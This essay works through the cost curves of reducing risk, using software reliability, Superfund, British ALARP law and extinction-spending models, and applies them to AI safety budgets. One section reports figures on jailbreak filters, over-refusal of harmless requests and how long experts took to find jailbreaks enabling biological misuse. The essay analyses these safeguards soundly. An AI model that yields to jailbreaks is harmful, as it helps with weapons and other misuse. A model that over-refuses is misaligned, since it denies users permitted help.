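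| Reduction in risk | Exponential: cost of the step | Exponential: cost per point | Power law (*a* = 1): cost of the step | Power law: cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% to 8% | $100 million | $12.5 million | $100 million | $12.5 million |
| 8% to 4% | $100 million | $25 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| 2% to 1% | $100 million | $100 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | $100 million | $1 billion | $8 billion | $80 billion |

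The first row is the same on both curves, so a developer that has halved its risk only once can't tell which curve it is on. The curves start to differ at the second halving. Neither ever reaches zero risk, and reducing the risk to 0.1% costs a further $732 million on the exponential curve and $15.9 billion on the power law.

An estimator with data on several past reductions can plot risk against spending. If the logarithm of the risk falls in a straight line as spending rises, the curve is exponential. If the line is straight only when both risk and spending are on logarithmic scales, the curve is a power law. This requires risk estimates precise enough to show a halving. If the staff's estimate of 1% could as easily be 3% or 0.3%, they can't tell whether the last billion dollars halved the risk.

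### Why each cut tends to cost more

Each further reduction in risk tends to cost more, partly because developers make the cheapest fixes first. If three independent fixes each remove one percentage point of risk and cost $5 million, $20 million and $300 million, a sensible developer makes them in that order. The cost per point rises even though none of the fixes became more expensive.

The rest of the rise comes largely from rare faults, which software engineers have studied for decades. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) describes a pattern that engineers noticed in telecommunications projects at Siemens. If they ranked a program's faults from most to least frequent, each fault caused failures at roughly a fixed fraction of the rate of the one before. Such a program has a few faults that often cause failures and many that rarely do.

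Suppose the fraction is 95%. Fixing the faults in order then lowers the failure rate by 5% each time, so about 14 fixes halve it, and the next 14 halve it again. A developer that mainly pays for repairs is therefore on the exponential curve. But testers usually have to wait for a fault to cause a failure before anyone can repair it, and the average wait doubles whenever the failure rate halves, so a developer that mainly pays for testing is on the power law, with *a* equal to 1.

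The Siemens pattern has reasonable support. A forecasting model based on this pattern made fairly steady predictions across projects from Siemens and the US Department of Defense, although on each project at least one other model did better.

In 1984, Edward Adams published a study of faults in IBM's large software products. About a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). A later talk, *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005), put the share of these "5000-year" faults at more than 60%, probably because it included the next-rarest group in Adams's data. Adams also found that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures that customers experienced, according to *Software metrics* (Fenton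 and Neil, 1999).

In a hypothetical program with 1,000 faults, ten each cause a failure every five years, and the other 990 each cause one every 5,000 years. Together, the ten common faults cause two failures a year, and the 990 rare ones cause about 0.2. Fixing the ten common faults removes 91% of the failures. To halve the remaining failures, the programmers have to find and fix 495 more faults.

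Adams concluded that a typical customer whose software had been in use for a long time should mostly leave the remaining faults alone and repair them only if they appeared, partly because repairs introduce new faults. That is good advice for an office computer, where a failure wastes an afternoon's work, but it is no use when the first failure could be fatal. A fault can also be rare for a customer but common for the developer. If it appears once in 5,000 years on one computer, it will appear 200 times a year across a million computers running all the time.

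Littlewood and Strigini also published test results that can be used to check the two curves. Testers ran a command and control system and fixed faults as they found them. At the 40th failure, they had run it for 6,380 units of time and could expect it to last 289 units before failing again. At the 130th, they had run it for 74,364 units and could expect it to last 1,054. By then they had done nearly 12 times as much testing as at the 40th failure, and the system was expected to fail about a quarter as often.

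On an exponential curve, each doubling of the time between failures would take the same amount of testing. Here the first doubling took roughly 20,000 units, and the time between failures still hadn't doubled again after another 48,000. The figures fit a power law with *a* of about 0.53, which means that each halving of the failure rate multiplied total testing by almost four. These figures come from one program, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently found diminishing returns in their work.

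They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it might be. A developer of a safety-critical system would have to test for a long time after each repair to rule this out, which is part of the wider cost of testing for rare failures.

### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A service that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one that works 99.99% has four. Each extra nine cuts failures tenfold. On the exponential curve, every extra nine costs the same amount. If each halving of the risk costs $100 million, each nine would cost about $332 million.

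The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress in self-driving was a "march of nines". "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. Karpathy had seen an almost perfect drive by a Waymo car around 2014, a decade before such cars were common. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

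This is an experienced engineer's impression, and he was unsure of the count. If Tesla's team and computing budget grew over those years, the cost per nine would also have risen, even at a steady pace.

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on running reliable services, gives a much steeper rule of thumb. It warns that an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. This cost consists of spare machines and the value of what the engineers would have built if they had not been working on reliability.

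If each improvement adds one nine, Google's figure matches a power law with *a* = 0.5, close to the value from the command and control system. That may be a coincidence, since the chapter gives no data for the figure and says only that the cost "may" rise this much.

The benefit of each improvement also shrinks. In the chapter's example, a service with $1 million in revenue gains $900, or 0.09% of its revenue, by going from 99.9% to 99.99% availability. By the same arithmetic, going from 99.99% to 99.999% would add $90. If that step cost 100 times as much as the one before, each dollar spent on it would return a thousandth as much.

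Both Karpathy's rule and Google's assume that enough work or money will add another nine, which isn't always true. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones examined 14 sets of failure records, mostly from military handbooks. In ten of them, the failure rate fell, usually fast at first, and then levelled off at a floor that averaged 17% of the initial rate. In the other four, the final failure rate was two to five times the initial rate. Jones estimated the initial rate from the time of the first failure alone, so one unusually early or late failure could change these percentages a lot. But a floor is plausible, because testers can only remove the faults their tests reveal.

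A floor on the risk changes the forecast more than the choice of curve does. Suppose that 1 point of the developer's 16% risk comes from something its safety work can't reduce, such as theft of the model by an insider. If each $100 million halves what remains of the other 15 points, then a billion dollars brings the total to just over 1%, and a second billion makes almost no difference. When an estimator sees the risk stop falling despite continued spending, the developer should switch to a different kind of work, here probably better security.

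### Breyer and the last 10 percent

The most quoted evidence that the last part of a risk is the most expensive to remove comes from government regulation. In his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, argued that regulators pursue a single goal so far that they do more harm than good. He called this problem "tunnel vision" or "the last 10 percent".

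His best-known example, retold in Zubler's (1994) review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, is a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. Spending another $9.3 million on cleanup would raise the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat the soil from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no children were eating the soil, and everyone involved agreed that more than half of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000 anyway.

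Zubler also quotes Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw regulation in the Reagan administration. DeMuth complained that regulators demand a 95% cut in some risk when a 90% cut would cost half as much. On his figures, each of the last five points costs 18 times as much as each of the first 90. If costs followed an exponential curve, going from a 90% cut to a 95% cut would add only 30% to the cost, because it halves the remaining risk just once more. Under a power law with *a* near 1, the cost would roughly double. DeMuth made up the figures to illustrate his complaint, but they show that his claim is much stronger than the observation that costs rise.

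Hamilton and Viscusi tested the idea on the Superfund toxic waste programme, using the risks and costs at 150 sites for which officials had chosen a clean-up plan in 1991 or 1992. *How costly is “clean”?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) reports that at most of the sites the clean-up would prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer, at a cost of over $100 million per case. According to their book, *Calculating Risks?*, 95% of the spending went to eliminate 0.5% of the cancer risk, a figure the economist Richard Porter calls the book's bottom line.

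If 95% of the money removed only 0.5% of the risk, the other 5% removed 99.5%. Removing each unit of risk in the expensive part would then have cost about 3,800 times as much as in the cheap part.

This figure mostly shows how enormously the sites differed, though it is often cited as proof that cleaning a site gets harder as the site gets cleaner. It comes from ranking the sites by the cost of each cancer prevented. Only 18 of the 150 sites had anyone living on them. At one site in California, Porter notes, officials' own cautious estimates implied 652 cancers if nobody cleaned it up. The officials spent heavily at sites where almost nobody was at risk, in part because they counted people who might live there one day. The figure gives a developer reason to ask where its risk is concentrated, but the developer can't use it to estimate how much harder it will be to halve one hazard a second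 time than the first.

Critics mainly reply that the study leaves out harms other than cancer. In *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Katherine Probst points out that Hamilton and Viscusi compared the entire cost of each clean-up with only the cancers it prevented, because they lacked data on other illnesses. Old mines are among the most expensive sites, and the main danger there is often lead, which damages the nervous system, so counting only cancers leaves out the benefit of cleaning up the lead. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, makes a similar complaint about Breyer, who counted the deaths that regulations prevented but ignored sickness and damage to ecosystems.

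Probst also objects to adding up cases at all. A site that gives three neighbours a high chance of cancer causes few cases in total, but those three people have a strong claim to protection. She also thinks it reasonable to consider future residents, because land use changes. Love Canal, the disaster that led to Superfund, happened after builders put houses on an old industrial site. In 1995 the government partly conceded this point to the other side when it began to base clean-ups on the likely future use of the land.

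The study does omit the benefits these objections describe. Counting them could well justify the spending on the mines and on some sites where a few people are in serious danger. But to close a gap of 3,800 to one across the whole programme, the uncounted benefits would have to be thousands of times larger than the counted ones, which is hard to believe for sites where nobody lives. Omitted benefits matter more for AI, because a developer that measures only the chance of extinction would conclude that most of its safety budget is wasted, when the same work may also be preventing fraud, cyberattacks and bad medical advice.

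### What AI safeguards cost

Many AI safeguards use computing power every time someone uses a model, and they also wrongly refuse some harmless requests. These refusals rise steeply as a filter gets stricter, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are dangerous. A filter stops 90 of them and also blocks 10,000 harmless requests, about 111 for each dangerous one it stops. A stricter filter stops 99 but blocks 100,000 harmless requests. Stopping the extra nine means refusing 90,000 more harmless requests, or 10,000 for each. These numbers are invented, but every filter that separates overlapping groups involves this kind of trade-off.

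In early 2025, Anthropic published figures for a pair of filters that check what users ask its Claude models and what the models answer. The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, for example with chemical weapons. In a test of 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in the sample. If the increase is real, it amounts to 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million ordinary requests. An earlier version had held up well against human attackers but refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

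A fall from 86% to 4.4% is 4.3 halvings, so each halving took about 5.5% more computing. That figure doesn't measure how much computing it would take to halve the risk of catastrophe, because an attacker who fails can try something else. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that cut the added computing cost to about 1% and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, or 5,000 in 10 million. Most of the saving came from running an inexpensive first check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive filter. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models (another invented figure), the change would cut the annual cost of this safeguard from $2.4 billion to $100 million. An estimate extrapolated from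 the 2025 figures would have been more than 20 times too high within a year.

Finding the remaining weaknesses has become more expensive. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that would get the first model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. The second model is better defended, but a developer who pays experts to find the next weakness has to pay for about 40 times as many hours.

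Nobody has comparable figures for the danger that a highly capable model pursues goals of its own. The evidence from software applies poorly to this danger, because a trained model doesn't have separate faults that a programmer can fix one by one, and retraining it to fix one behaviour can change others.

### Can risk fall in a straight line?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to forecast this larger risk, and assumes that each percentage point of reduction takes the same amount of time. It starts from a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if someone built a superintelligence immediately, and subtracts one percentage point for each year of alignment research. The model was meant to compare that gain with the other dangers humanity would face during a year's delay.

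The author knew about diminishing returns but expected them to be cancelled out, because the number of researchers would grow and their work would become more relevant as they got closer to the systems that mattered. A reader objected that it would be very surprising if reducing the risk from 50% to 49% took as long as reducing it from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The author replied that the model might have underestimated diminishing returns.

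On the exponential cost curve, going from 2% to 1% takes 34 times as much work as going from 50% to 49%, because the first step is a full halving of the risk and the second is about 3% of one. The two steps are 48 years apart in the model, so the amount of research would have to grow by about 8% a year to keep risk falling along the straight line. On a power law with *a* equal to 1, the step from 2% to 1% takes 1,225 times as much work, and research would have to grow by about 16% a year.

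The straight line is therefore more defensible than it may seem, at least for the first few decades. Risk can fall steadily even as each percentage point costs more to remove, as long as the budget grows too. But the line is a poor guide once the risk is low. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests treating the problem as solved when the risk reaches about 1 in 1,000. On the straight line, getting there from 1% takes less than a year. On the exponential curve, it takes as much work as going from 50% to 5%, which takes 45 years on the straight line. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to delay at a risk of 50%, but a developer with a threshold of 0.1% who relied on the straight line would badly underestimate the work remaining.

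### When the next cut is cheaper

One exception to rising costs is a new design that removes a whole class of hazard. For years most of the security holes in Android, Google's phone software, came from mistakes in handling memory, such as writing data past the end of the space set aside for it. Programmers could hunt for these mistakes one at a time, with diminishing returns. Google instead began writing new code in languages such as Rust, which reject most of these mistakes before the program can run. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security holes in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The safer method was also cheaper. In 2025 Google reported that changes written in Rust took less time to review and that engineers had to withdraw them less often.

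An estimator can look for such an opportunity by sorting past failures by cause. If one cause accounts for three quarters of the risk, a design that eliminates it reduces risk as much as two halvings. If there are a hundred causes of similar size, no single change will reduce it much. Designers may not be able to eliminate a dominant cause even after finding it, so a cautious estimator would base the forecast on the curve and assign a separate probability to a breakthrough.

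Early work can also have increasing returns. A developer may have to build test equipment and train staff before it can remove any risk, so the second $100 million it spends can reduce risk far more than the first. Nick Bostrom expects a similar pattern on a larger scale, with a burst of safety progress when researchers can first study a finished system.

Returns also increase when an attacker can choose between weak points. Suppose thieves could steal a model through either of two routes, each with a 90% chance of success, and would try both. Their overall chance is 99%. Closing one route lowers it by nine points, to 90%, and closing the other lowers it to zero. If both repairs cost the same, the second is ten times as good value. A manager who judged by the first alone would probably cancel the second.

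A falling cost per percentage point of risk removed, from one project to the next, is a sign of increasing returns. Before these figures exist, an estimator can ask whether the planned measures work separately or only together. If they work only together, the developer should estimate their cost as a package.

Developers can also confine an expensive measure to the few tasks that need it. In Google's data storage, services that people are waiting on use machines with plenty of spare capacity, while jobs that can wait run on fully loaded machines that may cost only 10% to 50% as much. Suppose that one AI task in a thousand could contribute to a catastrophe, and that a much safer system costs 100 times as much to run. Using that system for every task would multiply the bill by 100, but using it only for the dangerous ones would add about 10%.

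To find out whether this would work, an estimator needs to know what share of the serious incidents comes from what share of the tasks, and how many dangerous tasks the sorting misses. Staff can estimate the number missed by examining a random sample of the tasks that went to the cheap system. If the sorting misses 5% of the dangerous tasks, at least 5% of the original risk remains, however good the expensive system is. Once the risk is down to that level, any further money should go to better sorting.

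## Finding the point where further safety costs more than it is worth

A developer that can estimate how much it would cost to reduce a risk further can compare that cost with the harm it would prevent. The economist's rule is to keep reducing the risk while each step prevents more harm than it costs, and to stop when the two are equal.

Suppose a developer faces a 1% risk of a catastrophe, values the harm at $1 trillion, and can halve the risk repeatedly, at $100 million each time. The first halving removes half a percentage point of risk and so prevents $5 billion of expected loss. The sixth takes the risk from 0.031% to 0.016% and prevents $156 million, still more than the $100 million cost. The seventh would prevent only $78 million, so the developer should stop after the sixth.

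### The stopping rule

Developers can also buy safety in smaller steps than a halving. On the exponential cost curve, a developer that spends *x* has a total cost, counting the expected loss, of

*x* + *L* · *r*₀ · e^(−*kx*)

where *L* is the size of the loss. One more dollar lowers the expected loss by *k* × *L* × *r* dollars. That dollar is well spent while *kLr* is above 1, so the developer should stop when the residual risk reaches

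*r*\* = 1/(*kL*)

If each halving of the risk costs $100 million, *k* is about 6.9 per billion dollars. With a loss of $1 trillion, *kL* is about 6,900 and *r*\* is about 0.014%. Reducing the risk from 1% to that level costs $612 million.

If the loss is ten times larger, *r*\* is ten times smaller, and the developer spends another $332 million to reach it. Only an infinite loss gives an *r*\* of zero, and then the developer would have to keep spending forever. If the risk starts below *r*\*, the developer should spend nothing.

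The rule covers when to stop spending on safety. Whether to release the system is a separate question. If each halving of the risk cost $35 billion, *r*\* would be about 5%, and reducing the risk further would cost more than it was worth. But a 5% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is an expected loss of $50 billion, so the developer should abandon the system unless its benefits to society exceed that.

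The stopping point also depends heavily on the cost curve. On the power law with *a* equal to 1, a developer that has spent $100 million to bring its risk down to 16% should stop when the risk reaches √(*r*₀*x*₀/*L*), which is 0.4% for a loss of $1 trillion. That is 28 times the stopping point on the exponential curve, and reaching it takes $4 billion in total. A loss ten times larger lowers this stopping point only by a factor of about three.

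*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends capping such budgets, based on Gordon and Loeb's 2002 work on information security. They showed that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The exponential curve gives the same limit. If the starting risk is *m* times *r*\*, the best budget is ln(*m*)/*m* of the original expected loss, and this fraction peaks at 37% when *m* is about 2.7. The developer's $612 million is 6% of the $10 billion it stood to lose. But the cap can fail when safety measures work only as a package. If spending $600 million would eliminate a $1 billion expected loss and spending any less would achieve nothing, the package is worth buying even though it costs 60% of the expected loss.

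### How much to spend on extinction risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this kind of reasoning to a whole country. His model has two periods. In the first, which lasts about ten years, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on AI safety *x*. At the end of it, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

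*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) · β*V*

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption and β discounts the future slightly. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) · β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much spending that dollar on safety lowers the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of surviving. This is the same stopping rule as before, but measured in satisfaction instead of money.

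Jones rearranges the condition to get a quick estimate. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, times the risk itself, times the value of remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1%, and a cautious guess of 0.01 for the effect of spending, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of consumption.

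For the full calculation Jones needs a cost curve, and he uses an exponential one with a floor:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α measures how effectively spending reduces that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so the risk can never fall below 0.5%. Jones also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and he gives no weight to future generations.

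The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. Each year's worth of GDP halves the removable risk, so this spending cuts it from 0.5 to about 0.17 percentage points. Adding the 0.5 points that no spending can remove, the total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Spending, % of GDP a year | Risk remaining |
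|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |

The 0.17 points fit the formula 1/(*kL*), where α replaces *k* and *L* is the value of surviving. That value starts at roughly 120 years of income, since the person will be ten years older when the danger comes. It falls to about 86 at the optimum because people who have given up 15.8% of their income value each further dollar more.

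Three quarters of the remaining 0.67% is the floor, the part of the risk that Jones assumes no safety spending can remove. So the baseline doesn't show that society should accept two thirds of the risk because removing it is poor value. The only way to avoid the floor would be not to build the AI, an option Jones excludes by taking its development as given.

The spending figure depends on a pessimistic assumption about cost. Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so each halving in the baseline costs about $31 trillion. Even in the most optimistic of Jones's simulations, a halving costs more than $4 trillion. If a halving cost a hundredth of the baseline figure, or $310 billion, the same equations would give spending of about 0.9% of GDP a year and leave only about 0.001 points of removable risk. The budgets are enormous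 because the future is assumed to be valuable and safety work very expensive, and nobody knows whether safety work is that expensive.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar spent on safety costs more than the risk reduction is worth. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to eliminate that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. With a starting risk of 0.1%, the product is 0.3, and the money is better spent on consumption. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with starting risks from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. Raising the maximum starting risk to 10% increased the average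 to 20.7% and reduced the share of zero budgets to 12.8%.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law uses a version of the stopping rule that deliberately favours safety. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case brought by the widow of a miner killed when a section of underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave the risk in place only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

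ALARP rests on this test. Under ALARP, a company may have to install a safeguard that costs $2 for each dollar of harm it prevents, which an economist would reject. If the company must keep reducing risk until the cost is *D* times the benefit, the stopping point becomes 1/(*DkL*). With *D* equal to 10, the developer with a trillion-dollar loss has to reduce the risk to 0.0014% instead of 0.014%, the same as if the loss were ten times larger.

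No court has fixed *D*, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from the factors HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The expected harm over the plant's 25-year life is £9,283 at 2003 values. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

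Several of HSE's other rules favour safety. A company can't plead lack of money, and it must choose the lowest-risk option that passes the test. Inspectors compare each option with the present situation, not with the next cheapest option. A $1 billion package that cuts the developer's risk from 1% to 0.001% prevents nearly $10 billion of expected loss and passes easily, although its last $100 million prevents less than $10 million. Judged alone, that last step would fail even with a factor of 10. A company also can't use cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk that is intolerable to start with, so ALARP applies only below a fixed limit.

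There are good reasons to weight the comparison in favor of safety. The company pays for the safeguard while other people bear the risk, and the company usually makes the estimates. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, in which case a cost slightly over the limit is weak evidence that a safeguard isn't worth having. Estimates of the risk from AI often differ by more than a factor of ten, so even the largest weighting HSE uses might only offset one optimistic guess.

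Critics think the weighting has gone too far in nuclear power. A judge in a later case, *Quantum v Baker*, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a government taskforce cited the same concern in November 2025 when it recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government criticises a public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts a year from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The government says the target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. But it is also keeping the standard assumption that every dose does harm in proportion to its size, which implies that the upgrades have a tiny but real benefit. An explicit value for *D* would show whether that benefit is worth the cost.

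The government promised in March 2026 to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that, by late September, some of the promised clarifications of risk terms were more than 90 days late. The United States may go further. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that its nuclear regulator has proposed dropping a 50-year-old rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable". A radiation physicist told Brumfiel that the rule was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. An AI regulator that adopted ALARP without defining how large a disproportion counts as gross could expect similar disputes.

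### Self-driving cars and the price of perfection

Making a product safer can take time as well as money, and a safer product that arrives later may save fewer people. The best-known estimate of the lives lost to such a delay is for self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built to compare early and late introduction of the cars across 500 possible futures.

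In one modeled future, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve with use, becoming about 90% safer by 2035 and saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. Drivers adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives than waiting in the long term in all 500 modeled futures, and in the near term in most of them.

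These projections depend most on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could learn as much from simulations and small test fleets, waiting would do less harm. Kalra also warned that a crash by even a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, so she favoured a standard somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company and said this did not influence the report.

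The argument applies well to an AI system that does a dangerous job better than the people now doing it, if its mistakes are limited and its makers can learn from them. It is a poor fit for extinction, which nobody would survive to learn from. Early introduction saved 520,000 more lives than late introduction. If it had also added a 1 in 15,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected deaths from that chance would have cancelled the gain. Delaying a system with such a risk to make it safer can therefore be justified even if many people die in the meantime, but only if the delay actually reduces the risk.

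### Can a price for small risks cover everyone's death?

Both Jones's figures and HSE's depend on the *value of a statistical life*, which economists work out from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists ask people how much they would pay, or look at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs.

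Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this value to defend a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion.

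The package passes the test with fairly cautious values for life and time. The weakest assumption is the 0.1-point figure, which Shulman and Thornley argue is easy to reach but can't measure. If the true figure is below about 0.06 points, the package costs more than it is worth on the other assumptions.

*The value of a statistical life is not a good metric* objects to using the figure in debates about extinction because agencies apply it inconsistently and in particular circumstances. The values do vary a lot. HSE's checklist values a death at £1.3 million, far below the American figures even allowing for the checklist's age. But an error of this size matters less than it seems to. Halving the value of life in Jones's model still leaves spending at 8.3% of GDP. On the exponential curve, halving the loss doubles *r*\* and saves the developer the cost of halving the risk once.

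A harder problem is that people's answers about small risks may not scale up. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000, which is more than annual American GDP per person. Few people could pay that at once, and far fewer could pay the proportional $5 million for a 50% risk. Jones partly deals with this by spreading the payments over ten years and assuming that each dollar is harder to give up than the last. His method is reasonable for a 1% risk but much less convincing for the 10% or 50% risks that some AI researchers expect, which are thousands of times larger than the risks in the data.

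The price may also leave out much of what people would lose. A worker who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay expects that, if he dies, his children will live on and someone will remember him. Extinction would remove that comfort, and his extra pay doesn't compensate him for that loss. HSE says society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and it allows for this when it judges whether a cost is disproportionate. Economists usually study losses from which people recover, and *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, gives this as the main difference between those losses and extinction. For these reasons, the sum of eight billion individual values is better treated as a lower limit on the harm of extinction than as an estimate of it.

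### Counting people who don't exist yet

Moral philosophers disagree about whether extinction also harms the people who would have been born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and someone who is never born loses nothing. On the total view, the loss also includes the value of every good life that would have followed.

Jones includes future people by adding their welfare to the value of survival. Adding one generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American, triples that value. This raises the best safety budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP and lowers the remaining risk from 0.67% to 0.56%, close to the floor.

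Counting trillions of future people would raise the loss far more, but the effect on the budget depends on the cost curve. Suppose the loss is a million times larger than the developer's $1 trillion. On the exponential curve, the developer needs another 20 halvings, which cost about $2 billion. On the power law, its total budget rises a thousandfold, from $4 billion to $4 trillion. People who disagree about the value of the distant future might therefore agree on a budget if extra safety is cheap, but disagree sharply if it is expensive.

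Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can't base policy on the total view because it demands too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs nearly everything else, the government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for minute reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much. People can also think it especially bad for their own generation to be the last, out of respect for those who built what it inherited, without accepting unlimited sacrifices to prevent it. That concern adds a finite amount to the loss.

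Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, offer another challenge to the total view's usual conclusion. In standard population models, some other measures also have benefits that persist through all later generations, and these measures can do at least as much good per dollar as preventing extinction. Counting future generations therefore raises the value of other uses of the money as well as the value of preventing extinction.

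Discounting can make all of this irrelevant. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. At the 1.5% that HSE uses for health benefits, one life today is worth about 1,700 lives then. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) add that the discount rate should include the risk of extinction itself, since people have less reason to invest in a future that may not come. In their model, a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it. This effect changes the stopping rule only modestly. If an unrelated disaster had a 50% chance of ending humanity anyway, the loss from an AI catastrophe would halve, and the developer would pay for one fewer halving of the risk.

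### Who pays and who gains

The size of *L* depends on who does the calculation. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, even in a catastrophe that costs everyone else ten times as much. If it counts only its own losses, it stops reducing the risk at 0.14% instead of 0.014%. Even a company whose managers would die in the catastrophe has too little reason to spend on safety, since they would be counting only a few thousand of eight billion lives.

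Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Leigh notes that the costs of prevention fall on today's budgets, while much of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion project that lowers the chance of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the project isn't worth the money for the United States alone, but it would be for a group of countries that shared the cost. Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI to fund safety research. The tax would help with another problem he describes to Gilson, that each AI company expects its rivals to race ahead whatever it does.

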